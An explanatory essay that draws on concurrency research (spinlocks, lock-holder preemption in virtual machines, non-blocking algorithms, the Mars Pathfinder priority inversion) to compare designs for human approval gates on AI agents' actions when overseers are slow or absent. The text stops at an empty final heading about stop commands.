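# Blocking and non-blocking human oversight of AI agents: what lock-holder preemption teaches about overseers who do not answer

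## Locks, waiting and human approval: the terms of the comparison

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or moving money. People who deploy agents often require approval for certain actions. The agent submits the action it is about to take, and an overseer (a person, a team or an automated reviewer) answers yes or no. The point at which the agent submits the action is an oversight gate.

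A gate can fail because the overseer gives the wrong answer or no answer. Overseers sleep, sit in meetings and fall behind when requests pile up, so the gate's designer has to decide in advance what the agent does until they answer.

Programmers have worked on a similar problem since the 1960s. A computer that does several jobs at once can stall when one job takes something the others need and then stops running. Concurrent programming, the branch of computer science that deals with such systems, has precise names for these failures and designs that avoid them. Whether those designs help with human overseers depends on how well the two situations match, which takes a few definitions to judge.

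### Threads, locks and the paused holder

A thread is one of several sequences of instructions that a computer runs side by side. The scheduler, a part of the operating system, chooses which thread runs, when, and for how long. It can pause a thread partway through its work to let another run, which is called preemption. A programmer therefore cannot predict the order in which the steps of different threads will run.

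Threads that share data can corrupt it. The University of Washington course notes *Concurrency and Mutual Exclusion Reading* give the example of a bank account with 150 in it and two threads that each withdraw 100. Each thread reads the balance, checks that it covers the withdrawal, and writes back the balance less 100. If both threads read before either writes, both checks pass and both threads write 50, leaving a balance of 50 after withdrawals totalling 200.

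The usual fix is a lock, which lets only one thread at a time use a shared resource. The course notes compare it to a do-not-disturb sign. A thread hangs the sign on the account before it starts and takes it down when it finishes, and any other thread that finds the sign up waits. The work a thread does while it holds the lock is its critical section. With the lock, the second withdrawal begins only after the first has written the new balance of 50, so it fails the check.

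But a lock also makes every waiting thread depend on the thread that holds it. Lock-holder preemption occurs when the scheduler pauses the holder in the middle of its critical section. The textbook chapter *Locks* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019) works through the case of one processor and N threads. The scheduler may run each of the other N − 1 threads in turn, and each can spend its whole time slice checking the lock, because the only thread able to release it is not running. The effect depends on how much the lock covers. If one lock covers every account in the bank, pausing its holder stops all withdrawals. If each account has its own lock, pausing a holder stops only the withdrawals from that account.

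In the field's founding paper, *Solution of a Problem in Concurrent Programming Control*, Dijkstra (1965) required that a computer stopping well outside its critical section not block the others, but asked for no such protection against a computer that stops inside. Lamport (2021), in *Dijkstra Book Chapter on Concurrent Algorithms*, restates the condition as a rule that a process may halt only outside its critical section. Lamport also credits Dijkstra with seeing that the processes could represent things of very different speeds, "such as computers, printers, and humans". The original problem therefore allowed for a slow human, but not for one who walks off while holding the lock.

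### Safety and liveness

Two kinds of property matter when threads wait for each other. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, named them safety, meaning that something will not happen, and liveness, meaning that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact by treating a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it does so at an identifiable point, after which no continuation can satisfy it. For example, two threads are never in their critical sections at once. A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies it. For example, every request for service is eventually met.

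For a gate on payments, "no payment leaves without approval" is a safety property and "every payment request eventually gets a decision" is a liveness property. A designer needs to state both. The newsletter *Computer Things* points out that a system which "just sits there and does nothing" satisfies all safety properties. An agent that waits forever for an absent overseer also satisfies them, so safety requirements alone would not reveal the fault in a gate that nobody answers.

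A liveness property requires something to happen eventually but sets no deadline. An answer may still come after an hour of silence, or a year, so no finite wait proves a violation. With a deadline, the requirement becomes a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, provided the states record the time, because "Every request gets a decision within ten minutes" fails at an identifiable moment. Anyone who cares about delay at a gate therefore has to specify a time limit and what happens when it runs out.

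### Sharing without locks

A non-blocking algorithm is a way for threads to share data in which the pause or failure of one thread cannot stop the others. Herlihy (1993) gives a general recipe in *A Methodology for Implementing Highly Concurrent Data Objects*. A thread copies the current version of the data and changes the copy. It then replaces the original with the copy in a single operation, which succeeds only if no other thread has replaced the original in the meantime. If the operation fails, the thread starts again from the new version.

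In the bank account example, both threads read 150 and prepare a new balance of 50. One replacement succeeds. The other fails, so its thread reads again, finds 50 and refuses the withdrawal. The result is the same as with a lock, but if the scheduler pauses a thread halfway, that thread holds only a private copy that no other thread is waiting for.

Non-blocking algorithms come in three grades, which Herlihy and Shavit, in *On the Nature of Progress*, define by who is certain to finish:

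- An obstruction-free algorithm guarantees that a thread finishes its operation if it runs for long enough with no other thread taking steps. It promises nothing while several threads keep running at once.
- A lock-free algorithm guarantees that some thread always finishes, however the scheduler orders them. A particular thread may still lose every race.
- A wait-free algorithm guarantees that every thread that keeps running finishes its own operation, however slow the others are and even if they have halted.

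The basic copy-and-replace method is lock-free, since with n threads at least one of every n attempts must succeed. Making it wait-free usually requires what Herlihy and Shavit call helping, in which threads complete a slow thread's operation for it. Herlihy notes that these guarantees add overhead even when nothing fails or runs late.

Locks remain in wide use, but a lock guarantees progress only if every thread that takes it eventually releases it. Herlihy and Shavit call such guarantees dependent, because they depend on how the scheduler runs threads. This reliance is mostly reasonable for threads, since schedulers "rarely, if ever, halt threads holding locks", although they may well delay them. A gate that waits for an overseer similarly depends on the overseer eventually answering, which no operating system guarantees.

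### Four designs for a gate

Designers of oversight gates have four main options. They differ most in what silence from the overseer does.

| Design | How it works | What silence does to the gated action | What silence does to everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking gate | The agent does nothing else, and gives up nothing it holds, until the overseer answers. | It does not happen. | The agent's other work stops, and so does any work that needs something the agent holds. |
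| Parked action | The agent sets the action aside and releases what it holds. | It does not happen, but stays ready for an answer. | Other work goes on, except for steps that need the action's result. |
| Veto window | The overseer has a set time in which to object. | It goes ahead when the time runs out. | Work that depends on the action waits for the length of the window at most. |
| After-the-fact review | The action runs first and the overseer examines it later. | It has already happened, and it stands. | Other work goes on, and may build on an action that nobody has checked. |

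Engineers say a gate fails closed if it refuses the action when no answer comes, and fails open if it lets the action go ahead. A veto window fails open by design, and after-the-fact review does so in effect. A blocking gate with no time limit prevents the action, as a gate that fails closed does, but it leaves the agent waiting endlessly, whereas a refusal would free the agent to release what it holds and try something else. A designer who adds a time limit to a blocking gate or a parked action must choose whether its expiry counts as refusal or approval.

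Failing closed is harmless only if the refusal leaves the system in a safe state, meaning one in which it can remain without an answer and cause no harm. Leaving an email unsent is normally safe in this sense, but a car stopped in the middle of a junction can cause harm by staying there. The maxim that a system which does nothing breaks no safety property does not help here, because "the car does not obstruct the junction" is also a safety property.

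After-the-fact review resembles optimistic concurrency control in databases, which Herlihy cites as a distant relation of the copy-and-replace recipe. Transactions run without waiting for one another, and the system then checks for conflicts before each one commits, so a transaction that fails the check has changed nothing. An agent's action, however, has already taken effect when an overseer reviews it after the fact, and undoing it may be hard or impossible.

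Whatever its design, an approval gate has to handle an overseer's silence without information about the cause. Herlihy's model of concurrent systems assumes that one process "cannot tell whether another has halted or is just running very slowly". Similarly, an agent that has waited five minutes cannot tell whether the overseer is about to answer or has gone home, unless it receives some other signal.

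### Who holds the lock?

Locks map onto oversight in two ways, and a designer needs to know which one applies, because the remedies differ.

The overseer can be seen as the lock holder, with permission to act as the locked resource and the agent as a thread waiting for it. When a supervisor who approves payments leaves to deal with something else, the supervisor is like the paused thread, and every agent that needs their permission waits. The remedies are on the human side, either shielding the supervisor from interruptions or letting a colleague give permission too.

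The agent can also be the lock holder. It has taken something that others need, such as a file, an account or a stretch of road, and it reaches an approval gate before giving it back. Like a scheduler, the gate then pauses a lock holder in the middle of a critical section. In this case, the remedy is to change the order of the agent's steps, so that it either releases the resource before submitting the action for approval or submits the action before taking the resource.

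Lock-holder preemption is a closer analogy when the agent is the holder, because other users are queuing for a definite resource. It is a looser analogy when the overseer is the holder, because a paused thread needs only processor time to finish its critical section and release the lock, whereas an overseer who comes back may refuse approval.

A payment shows the difference. Suppose several agents pay a company's bills from one account, which holds 150. One of them is due to pay an invoice of 100, and payments of that size need a yes from the finance manager, who is on a flight. If the agent holds nothing when it submits the payment, the invoice stays unpaid and the other agents go on settling small bills that need no approval. The manager's absence costs the company one late payment. (Under a blocking gate the agent's own remaining jobs wait as well, so an agent's time is itself something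 held if others are counting on it.)

Now suppose the agent locks the account first, so that the balance cannot change between its check and the payment, and then submits the payment for approval. The gate and the flight are the same as before. The gate alone stalled only this payment, but now every other agent with a bill to pay from that account must also wait for the manager to land, including one with a bill for 5 that needs no approval.

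Without the lock, another agent may draw the balance down to 50 while the request sits in the manager's inbox, and the manager may then approve a payment the account can no longer cover. An agent that waits without a lock must therefore check the balance again once the manager answers, much as a thread in Herlihy's recipe installs its copy only if the original is unchanged. The check and the payment must happen as one step, under a brief lock or its non-blocking equivalent, but this step doesn't involve waiting for a person.

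The manager can also be the shared resource. If a second agent has its own large invoice, it waits for the same flight to end, even though no one has locked the account, because both agents need the same person's attention.

A slow overseer answers late. An overloaded overseer receives requests faster than anyone could handle them, so the queue grows even if the overseer never stops working. An absent overseer does not answer at all. In each case, a gate can cause harm by letting through the action it governs, by holding that action back, or by stopping other work around it. Which of the four designs fails acceptably under these conditions?

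## Lock-holder preemption in virtual machines

Engineers have measured lock-holder preemption in virtual machines for more than twenty years, and they have tried several remedies that a designer of oversight gates might also think of. A virtual machine is a computer imitated in software. Several can share one physical machine, and each runs its own operating system, called the guest, as if it had the hardware to itself. A program called the hypervisor gives each virtual processor a turn on a real one, typically lasting milliseconds, and then pauses it so another can run.

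### How a short lock becomes a long one

Operating systems protect much of their internal data with spinlocks. A processor that finds a spinlock taken keeps checking it until it is free, and does nothing else in the meantime. For a wait of a microsecond or two, this takes less time than switching to other work and back. Spinning makes sense only if the processor holding the lock keeps running. An operating system can largely ensure this on real hardware, but not in a virtual machine, where the hypervisor cannot detect the guest system's locks and may pause a virtual processor at any point.

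Rao and Dunlap, in *Benchmarking the new PV ticketlock implementation*, go through what happens next:

1. Virtual processor A takes a spinlock.
2. Before A finishes, the hypervisor pauses it to let another virtual processor run.
3. Virtual processor B needs the same lock and starts to spin.
4. B goes on spinning until the hypervisor runs A again and A releases the lock, or until B's own turn ends.

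They put the wait at several milliseconds to hundreds of milliseconds. B looks busy throughout, so it uses processor time that A or another virtual machine needs. The hypervisor may even have paused A to favour B, which makes the problem similar to priority inversion, where an urgent job waits for a less urgent one.

Suppose the critical section takes 2 microseconds and the hypervisor pauses the lock holder for 30 milliseconds. The lock is then held about 15,000 times as long as usual. If three other virtual processors spin for the whole pause, the machine wastes 90 milliseconds of processor time waiting for 2 microseconds of work. For a reviewer who normally decides in two minutes, the same factor would mean a wait of almost three weeks.

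How often a pause catches a lock holder depends on how much of the time a virtual processor holds a lock. If it holds one for 2 microseconds in every millisecond, a pause at a random moment has a 1 in 500 chance of catching it with the lock. *Towards Scalable Multiprocessor Virtual Machines* (Uhlig et al., 2004) reports measurements of locking in Linux on a four-processor machine. The chance of pausing a lock holder was 0.04% for computation-heavy work and 39% for work heavy in input and output. Yet the average hold was slightly shorter for a busy web server (2.2 microseconds) than for a program that renders images (3.0 microseconds). Keeping critical sections short therefore doesn't prevent lock-holder preemption if the system enters them often enough.

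To measure how much lock-holder preemption slows a system, Uhlig and colleagues ran two virtual machines as web servers and a third that used up processor time. They gave the servers two, three or four processors and between 15% and 33% of the physical machine's capacity. Avoiding lock-holder preemption raised throughput by up to 28% over ordinary spinlocks. The test was designed to stress the parts of Linux that use locks heavily, so most systems would gain less.

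In *How to Deal with Lock-Holder Preemption*, Friebel (2008) used a more everyday job, compiling the Linux kernel inside a virtual machine. The guest spent 0.2% of its processor time spinning when nothing else competed for the processors, and 7.6% (9 of 117 seconds) when an endless loop did.

### Why serving waiters in order makes it worse

With a simple spinlock, the first waiting processor that detects the lock is free takes it. A processor can lose out repeatedly this way, so Linux adopted ticket locks. Each processor takes the next number when it arrives, and the lock goes to waiters in that order. On real hardware, this makes waiting times more predictable.

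In a virtual machine, if a lock serves waiters in order, a paused waiter can hold up everyone behind it. Suppose A holds the lock, B is next and C is third. A runs again and releases the lock, but the hypervisor has paused B. C is running and the lock is free, yet C has to spin until B has had its turn. With a simple spinlock, C would have taken the lock at once. If each processor ahead causes another 30-millisecond pause, the tenth waiter waits 300 milliseconds.

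eSk (2008), in *Ticket spinlocks and MP-guest kernels*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, predicted this in February of that year. Friebel's measurements in October bore it out. The compile job that took 35 seconds against the competing loop with ordinary spinlocks took 2,825 seconds, about 47 minutes, with ticket locks. The guest spent 99.3% of its processor time spinning. Linux later dropped ticket locks for this reason, according to Ishiguro, Yasuno and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Excessive vCPU Spinning in VM-Agnostic KVM*.

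A company that requires several people to approve a request in a fixed order creates a similar queue. The third approver may be at their desk and ready to sign, but must wait until the second returns from holiday and signs.

### What each remedy needs to know about the holder

One remedy, coscheduling, needs no information about the lock holder. The hypervisor runs all of a virtual machine's processors at the same time and pauses them together, so none of them spins while the holder is paused. But this ties up real processors for virtual ones that have nothing to do, and Uhlig and colleagues rejected it for that reason. The other remedies leave processors free for useful work, but each requires some information about the holder.

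To delay a pause until a virtual processor releases its locks, the hypervisor needs information about whether it holds any, and roughly for how long. Uhlig and colleagues tested a scheme in which the guest sets a flag before taking a lock, to request no interruption for a set number of microseconds. If a pause is due during that time, the hypervisor delays it, and the guest gives up the processor as soon as it has released its last lock. A guest that exceeds this limit loses the protection and some of its future processor time. They found that 20 microseconds would cover more than 98% of the periods in which Linux held locks.

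They also modelled a version for guests that nobody can modify. A guest kernel releases its locks before it returns to running an ordinary program, so the hypervisor can treat that moment as safe. This is a crude guide, since the web server's unsafe periods averaged 1.4 milliseconds although the locks themselves lasted about 2 microseconds, and the server spent only 1.1% of its time in a safe state. The method still matched the flag's throughput in their tests, because over 96% of the unsafe periods ended within the hypervisor's one-millisecond limit on delaying preemption.

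An older variant warns the program instead. Michael and Scott (1998), in *Nonblocking Algorithms and Preemption-Safe Locking on Multiprogrammed Shared Memory Multiprocessors*, describe a research system, Psyche, that set a visible flag a fixed time before each pause. A thread checked the flag before entering a critical section and, if it was set, could give way and take the lock later. This works only if the programmer knows the longest time a critical section can take, which is not always possible.

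Linux 7.0, released in 2026, also offers delayed preemption to ordinary threads. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Restartable Sequences* page, the extra time is 5 microseconds by default and 50 at most, with a timer to stop threads from abusing it. Gleixner (2025), in *[patch V6 00/11] rseq*, which introduced the code to other kernel developers, called the feature opportunistic and said it lacks the guarantees of a stricter protocol.

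A dispute over the same version shows why the length of the critical section matters. Dipietro, in *[PATCH 0/1] sched*, a message to kernel developers in April 2026, reported that the database PostgreSQL ran at about half its former speed because Linux 7.0 had changed its rules for pausing threads. On a 96-processor cloud machine, it handled about 51,000 transactions a second, against 99,000 with the change reversed, and spent 55% of its processor time spinning on one lock. The kernel developer Peter Zijlstra replied that PostgreSQL should ask for the extra time. Andres Freund, who works on PostgreSQL, could not at first reproduce the slowdown on a smaller machine of another type. He then pointed to the use of small memory pages, with which threads held the lock for orders of magnitude longer than intended. If he is right, the new rules for pausing exposed a critical section that was already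 too long.

**Yielding to the holder.** A virtual processor waiting for a lock can give up its turn so that the holder runs sooner, but the hypervisor has to know which one holds it. Friebel changed the guest so that a virtual processor notified the hypervisor when it had spun for unusually long. The hypervisor then ran another virtual processor of the same machine, favouring likely holders and avoiding any that had recently yielded. Spinning fell from 7.6% to almost nothing, and the job finished 3.9% sooner. With ticket locks, the running time dropped from 47 minutes to 34 seconds.

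Uhlig and colleagues tried a cruder version, in which a waiter gave up its turn without choosing a successor, and it often did worse than plain spinning. A waiter that keeps spinning may still get the lock and use the rest of its turn, while one that yields has to wait for its next turn. Their tests used web servers and Friebel's used a compile job, so the two results do not isolate the value of choosing the right successor, but together they suggest that it helps.

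A paravirtual guest is an operating system modified to run under a hypervisor. Rao and Dunlap describe ticket locks for such guests. A virtual processor that has spun past a threshold marks the lock and goes to sleep, which frees the real processor for other work. It needs no information about the holder, because a long wait means the holder is probably not running. When the holder releases the lock, it checks for the mark and has the hypervisor wake the next waiter in line, so the free lock is not left to a waiter that is still asleep. The method does nothing directly to get the holder running again, but it reduces the processor time spent waiting.

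**Detecting long spinning in hardware.** Intel and AMD processors can recognise a spin loop by the pause instruction that programmers put in it. When the loop runs past a threshold, the processor exits to the hypervisor. The guest needs no changes, but the exit shows only that a virtual processor has been waiting for a long time, not which lock it is waiting for, which virtual processor holds it, or whether the holder has been preempted.

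The threshold is hard to choose. If it is too high, waiters waste time on a paused holder. If it is too low, the hypervisor removes waiters that were about to get the lock, and they have to queue for a processor again. Shan, Ding and Gehani (2015), in *APLE*, cite a virtual machine with 80 processors that started up in 25 seconds without the detection and in 369 seconds with it. In their own tests, a file-system benchmark ran best with a threshold of 8,192 processor cycles and a data-clustering benchmark with 16,384. They raised throughput by up to 68% by continually adjusting the threshold according to the time measured as lost to futile spinning and switching.

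Even with a good threshold, the hypervisor has to guess which virtual processor to run next. KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, tries a machine's virtual processors roughly in rotation. Ishiguro and colleagues tested it on 12 benchmarks and found losses of up to 45%. On average, it handled 70% of the long spins successfully. In the bad cases, it intervened more than 600 times in a row while the guest stayed stuck at the same place in the code. Sometimes KVM chose the wrong virtual processor, and sometimes Linux's scheduler did not run the one it chose. A 41-line change improved performance by up to 80%.

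Both faults were still present in June 2026, when Li (2026), in *[PATCH v3 00/10] sched/fair, KVM*, proposed further changes. On a 16-core machine shared by two to four guests, Li measured improvements of 4.5% to 15.6%. Much of the remaining difficulty comes from waits for another processor to respond to a signal, which the hypervisor cannot distinguish from waits for a lock.

### A counter without a lock

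All of these remedies keep the lock, whereas a non-blocking algorithm removes it. The simplest example is a shared counter that stands at 7, to which three threads must each add 1.

With a lock on the count, the first thread takes the lock and reads 7, and then the scheduler pauses the thread. The second and third threads find the lock taken and wait. When the first thread runs again, it writes 8 and releases the lock, and the others bring the count to 9 and then 10. The final count is correct, but none of the threads could update it during the pause.

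The version without a lock relies on compare-and-swap, an instruction built into most modern processors. A thread supplies a memory location, an expected value, and a new value. The processor writes the new value only if the location still holds the expected one, and reports whether it did. No other thread can change the location between the comparison and the write.

The first thread again reads 7 and computes 8, but the scheduler pauses it before its compare-and-swap. The second thread reads 7 and swaps in 8. The third reads 8 and swaps in 9. When the first thread resumes, its compare-and-swap fails and changes nothing, because the count is now 9 instead of 7. The thread then reads 9, computes 10 and swaps in 10. The final count is 10, as before, and the pause delayed only the first thread.

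### Helping

Some operations need more than one step, and a pause between steps could leave the data half changed. Non-blocking algorithms deal with this by helping, in which one thread completes another's operation. (Friebel uses the phrase "helping locks" for yielding to a paused holder, but there the holder still does its own work.)

Michael and Scott's queue, for example, is a chain of items with a marker, the tail, that points to the last one. To add an item, a thread uses one compare-and-swap to link it to the last item and a second to move the tail to it. If the scheduler pauses the thread between the two steps, the new item is in the chain but the tail still points to the item before it.

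A second thread adding an item detects that another item already follows the tail. It moves the tail forward, then adds its own item. When the first thread resumes and tries to move the tail, the attempt fails harmlessly because the second thread has already moved it.

One thread can help finish another's operation because the operation has only one correct outcome and shared memory contains everything needed to reach it. A reviewer's unfinished judgement meets neither condition, so helping does not carry over to human decisions.

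### What the non-blocking versions gain and cost

Michael and Scott used a machine with 12 processors to compare ordinary locks, preemption-safe locks that delayed the pause, and non-blocking algorithms. One processor interrupted the others every 10 milliseconds to simulate up to three applications sharing the machine. In each test, the threads carried out a million operations, or pairs of operations, on one data structure.

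As more applications shared the machine, ordinary locks slowed down badly, while preemption-safe locks and non-blocking structures barely changed. On 11 processors, the non-blocking structures outperformed preemption-safe locks by more than 55% for a counter, more than 45% for a stack and more than 40% for a queue. The simple non-blocking structures also performed better when the machine ran a single application and lock-holder preemption was not an issue. Much of their advantage over preemption-safe locks therefore came from accessing less memory and letting more operations overlap. Preemption-safe locks protected against pauses nearly as well.

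The result reversed for a heap, a more complicated structure that keeps items in order of priority. The non-blocking heap was slower than the heap with a preemption-safe lock under all conditions. In a route-finding program that used several structures, the fastest version combined a non-blocking stack and counters with a heap under a preemption-safe lock. The hardware dates from the 1990s, so the percentages will not carry over to current machines, but the reason given for the reversal is more general: the more complex a structure is, the more copying and checking it takes to update without a lock.

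The first drawback is that threads must retry. A thread whose compare-and-swap fails has wasted the work it did to prepare, and threads waste a lot of work when many of them compete. Michael and Scott reduced collisions by making each thread wait a little longer after every failure before it tried again.

Retries can also starve a thread that takes longer than the others to prepare its change. Suppose a thread needs 10 microseconds to work out a new value and others change the data every 5 microseconds. Its compare-and-swap will fail each time until the others change the data less often. An agent faces the same risk if it waits a day for approval, finds that the facts have changed, and has to ask again from the beginning.

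The largest drawback of non-blocking algorithms is that they are hard to design correctly. Good ones for a particular data structure are, in Michael and Scott's words, "sufficiently tricky to devise" that each tended to get its own paper. While testing earlier published queues, they found two that could permanently lose an item if one thread ran slowly. A subtler problem can occur when a value changes and then changes back while a thread is paused. The thread's compare-and-swap then succeeds even though the data is no longer what the thread examined. The usual protection is to store a version number beside the value and increment it with every change.

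### Counterparts for a human reviewer

Protected reviewing time corresponds to delayed preemption. A reviewer who has opened a request puts off calls and meetings until they finish it or reach a time limit. This helps when other duties pull reviewers away halfway through a request, but not when no one has opened it.

A warning that the reviewer is away corresponds to the flag in Psyche. If the finance manager's calendar shows a flight, a payment agent can check the calendar before locking the account and then submit the request without holding any locks. The agent can also use the warning to distinguish a slow reviewer from an absent one.

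Relieving a reviewer of other work is similar to yielding processor time to the lock holder. It should be easier in an office than in a hypervisor, because an approval request normally names its approver, whereas KVM's main difficulty was finding out which virtual processor the others were waiting for. Reminders and escalations have the same timing problem as hardware spin detection. They can come too early and interrupt a reviewer who was about to answer, or come too late, after the time has been lost.

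A thread sleeping while it waits for a paravirtual lock is like a parked action, since both free capacity for other work and resume on a signal. But the thread can still hold other locks while it sleeps, whereas an agent that parks an action holds nothing.

A deputy reviewer has no exact equivalent among threads, because no other thread can safely release a paused thread's lock. The closest is helping, in which another thread completes the stalled thread's operation, but a deputy has to judge the request afresh. The organisation therefore has to give the deputy authority and access to the same information before the first reviewer becomes unavailable.

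## Interrupt handlers and the Mars Pathfinder resets

In a virtual machine, the processors waiting for a paused lock holder are usually doing work no more urgent than the holder's. The harm can be greater when urgent code has to wait for less urgent code. This happens when an interrupt handler needs a lock held by the code it interrupted, or when a high-priority task needs a lock held by a low-priority task that never gets to run. A command to stop an AI agent is also urgent, and it can get stuck in either way.

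### A handler that waits for the code it interrupted

An interrupt is a signal, for example from a network card with new data, that makes a processor suspend what it is doing and run a short routine called an interrupt handler. The suspended code resumes only when the handler returns. The Linux kernel documentation's *Locking lessons* page shows how this can end in deadlock, a state in which each party waits for the other and neither can move:

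1. A thread takes a spinlock.
2. An interrupt arrives on the same processor, which suspends the thread and starts the handler.
3. The handler needs the same lock, finds it taken and starts to spin.
4. The thread cannot release the lock until the handler returns, and the handler cannot return until it has the lock.

A preempted lock holder eventually gets the processor back, but this thread never does. If the interrupt arrives on a different processor, there is no deadlock, because the thread keeps running and soon releases the lock.

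Testing can easily miss the fault. Suppose a thread holds the lock for 2 microseconds once a second, and an interrupt arrives at a random moment once a second. The interrupt will arrive while the lock is held on average once every 500,000 seconds, or nearly six days.

Kernel programmers prevent the deadlock by disabling interrupts on the local processor before taking any lock that a handler also uses. This makes locking slower, and the processor can't respond to devices while interrupts are disabled, so the critical section has to be short. In *Unreliable Guide To Locking*, Russell passes on kernel developer Pete Zaitcev's rule of thumb that nobody should hold a spinlock for more than five lines of code.

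Ordinary programs have the same problem with signals, which the operating system uses to notify a program of events such as a user's request to quit. A signal handler can start at almost any point in the program, including halfway through a change to shared data. The Linux man-pages' *signal-safety(7)* gives the example of a program that is printing text when a signal arrives. If the print function has updated only part of its internal buffer and the handler also prints, the second print call works on inconsistent data, with unpredictable results.

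A function is async-signal-safe if a signal handler can safely call it. Such a function either works correctly when a second call begins before the first has finished, or cannot be interrupted by a signal handler. Programmers can restrict their handlers to these functions, or they can block signals whenever the main program does something unsafe. The Linux man-pages describe blocking as difficult in any complex program, so most programmers restrict the handler, but whether a function is safe depends on its implementation. The POSIX standard, which many operating systems follow, lists `aio_suspend` as safe, but the version in the widely used GNU C library takes a lock internally and is therefore unsafe.

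A handler can avoid most of these problems by just setting a flag and returning. The main program checks the flag later, when it holds no locks. Linux handles hardware interrupts in a similar way. According to Russell, the handler often just queues work for other code to process later. (That code still has to disable interrupts briefly while it takes work out of the queue, because the handler uses the queue too.) The drawback is that the program can't respond to the event until it next checks the flag, which it never does if it is stuck.

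### The resets on Mars

The Mars Pathfinder spacecraft landed on 4 July 1997. A few days later, soon after it began collecting weather data, its computer started resetting itself. Reeves (1997), who had led the spacecraft's software team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, explained the cause in *What really happened on Mars?*

Pathfinder had one processor, which ran many tasks in order of priority. A shared data line, the bus, connected the processor to the instruments and worked in 125-millisecond cycles. A setup task prepared the bus for its next cycle and had almost the highest priority on board. A distribution task ranked third and delivered the data the bus had collected. A weather task had one of the lowest priorities.

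The failure went as follows:

1. The weather task called a standard operating-system function, `select`, to wait for new messages. Inside this function, the task took a lock on an internal list. It was about to release the lock when several medium-priority tasks preempted it.
2. The distribution task started and tried to send the weather task its latest data. This required the same lock, so the distribution task had to wait.
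3. The medium-priority tasks went on running. The weather task ranked below them, so it could not run for long enough to release the lock.
4. The setup task started its next round, found that the distribution task had not finished, and reset the computer.

This is priority inversion. The distribution task had to wait for medium-priority tasks that it outranked, because they were keeping the lock holder off the processor. For example, if the weather task needed another 0.1 milliseconds to release the lock and the medium-priority tasks had 60 milliseconds of work left, the distribution task would wait 60.1 milliseconds, almost half a cycle.

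Most of the tasks that used data from the bus could not have caused this delay. They read the data from double-buffered memory, in which the writer fills one copy while readers use another. Only the weather task received its data through the message system that contained the lock.

The team had seen the problem before landing but could not reproduce it, and gave priority to the entry and landing software. The problem appeared only when the spacecraft was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were very busy. Before launch, the team had tested up to the highest data rates it expected, but the actual rates on Mars were higher, which Reeves called the "better than we could have ever imagined" case.

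After the resets began, the engineers ran the same activities repeatedly on a copy of the system in their laboratory, with a tool that recorded what each task did. They reproduced the failure in less than 18 hours, and the recording made the cause obvious.

### Lending the holder a higher priority

Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky (1990) described the remedy, priority inheritance, in *Priority Inheritance Protocols*. A job that holds a lock temporarily takes on the highest priority of any job waiting for that lock. The weather task would have run at the distribution task's priority until it released the lock, and the medium-priority tasks would have had to wait. In the example above, the distribution task's delay falls from 60.1 milliseconds to about 0.1.

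Inheritance also passes along a chain. If an urgent job waits for a second job, which is waiting for a third, the third inherits the urgent job's priority.

Sha and colleagues showed that if n lower-priority jobs and m locks could delay a job, the number of critical sections it waits for is at most the smaller of n and m. With three such jobs and four locks, it waits for at most three critical sections, or 6 milliseconds if none lasts longer than 2 milliseconds. They also proposed a stricter method, the priority ceiling protocol, which reduces the limit to one critical section and prevents deadlock, but requires programmers to work out in advance which jobs use which locks.

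The operating system, VxWorks, offered priority inheritance as an option, but its maker, Wind River, had left it off for the locks inside `select` to save time. The engineers could switch it on only for all such locks at once, so they asked Wind River to analyse the effects and tested the change extensively. They then sent the spacecraft the differences between the old software and the new, and a program on board installed them, which ended the resets. *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* (Dr. Dobb's, 1999) adds that the spacecraft carried two copies of its software and that the team always kept one original intact so that the computer had a clean copy to start from.

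A popular version of the story appears in *What really happened on Mars?* (Jones, 1997), a summary of a talk by David Wilner of Wind River. According to this account, engineers fixed the fault through a debugging tool left in the software by luck, and each reset lost data. Reeves replied a week later that the team had kept its debugging features on purpose, had not used that tool for the repair, and had lost none of the data already collected.

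Yodaiken (2004), in *Against priority inheritance*, points out that priority inheritance needs a single identifiable lock holder to promote. If the holder is waiting for a message that any of several tasks might send, the system cannot determine which of them to promote. Yodaiken would prefer to remove the competition for the lock, for instance with buffers like those Pathfinder's other tasks used, or to make critical sections short and uninterruptible. Yodaiken had a commercial interest, since FSMLabs, the company behind the report, made an operating system whose core omitted inheritance. But Yodaiken also identified a real error in the 1990 method. A job that held two locks and released one could drop back to its old priority while an urgent job was still waiting for the other.

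Zhang, Urban and Wu, in *Priority Inheritance Protocol Proved Correct*, repaired the error and had a computer check the proof. In their version, the holder keeps the highest priority of the jobs still waiting for it. They stress that no such method can help if the holder never releases the lock. They reject Yodaiken's uninterruptible critical sections for systems whose urgent threads have strict deadlines.

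An approval queue could use the same idea. Suppose a payment agent has locked the company account and is waiting for the finance manager to approve a small invoice, while another agent needs the account to pay salaries by five o'clock. The invoice should inherit the urgency of the salaries and move to the top of the manager's list, even though it looks trivial on its own. This requires the system to record which agent holds the account and which agents are waiting for it. Reordering the queue would help if the manager is overloaded, but not if the manager is on a flight and isn't approving anything.

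The limits Sha and colleagues derived would not apply to this agent anyway. The researchers assume that a job never suspends itself partway through, and they suggest treating one that does as two jobs. They also assume that a job releases all its locks by the time it ends. To meet both assumptions, the agent would have to park the payment instead of holding the account while it waits.

### What the watchdog did

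A watchdog restarts or shuts down a system when an expected sign of progress does not arrive in time. On Pathfinder, the setup task served as the watchdog by checking in each cycle whether the distribution task had finished. It could detect the failure because it had a higher priority than the tasks causing the delay and did not need the lock.

The resets were tolerable because the team had planned for them. The computer recovered the data in its memory, provided it had not lost power, and the team had tested that the spacecraft could survive several resets during its descent through the atmosphere. Each reset still cancelled the rest of the day's commands, delaying the remaining work until the next day. A reset also cleared the stuck lock without removing the cause, so the fault returned whenever the same tasks were busy again.

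A time limit on an approval gate has the same weakness. It lets the agent release what it holds, but if the agent resubmits the request to the same absent manager, the request will time out again. A designer should therefore count expired requests and alert someone when they recur, just as the Pathfinder team had to find out why its computer kept resetting.

### What a stop command must not need

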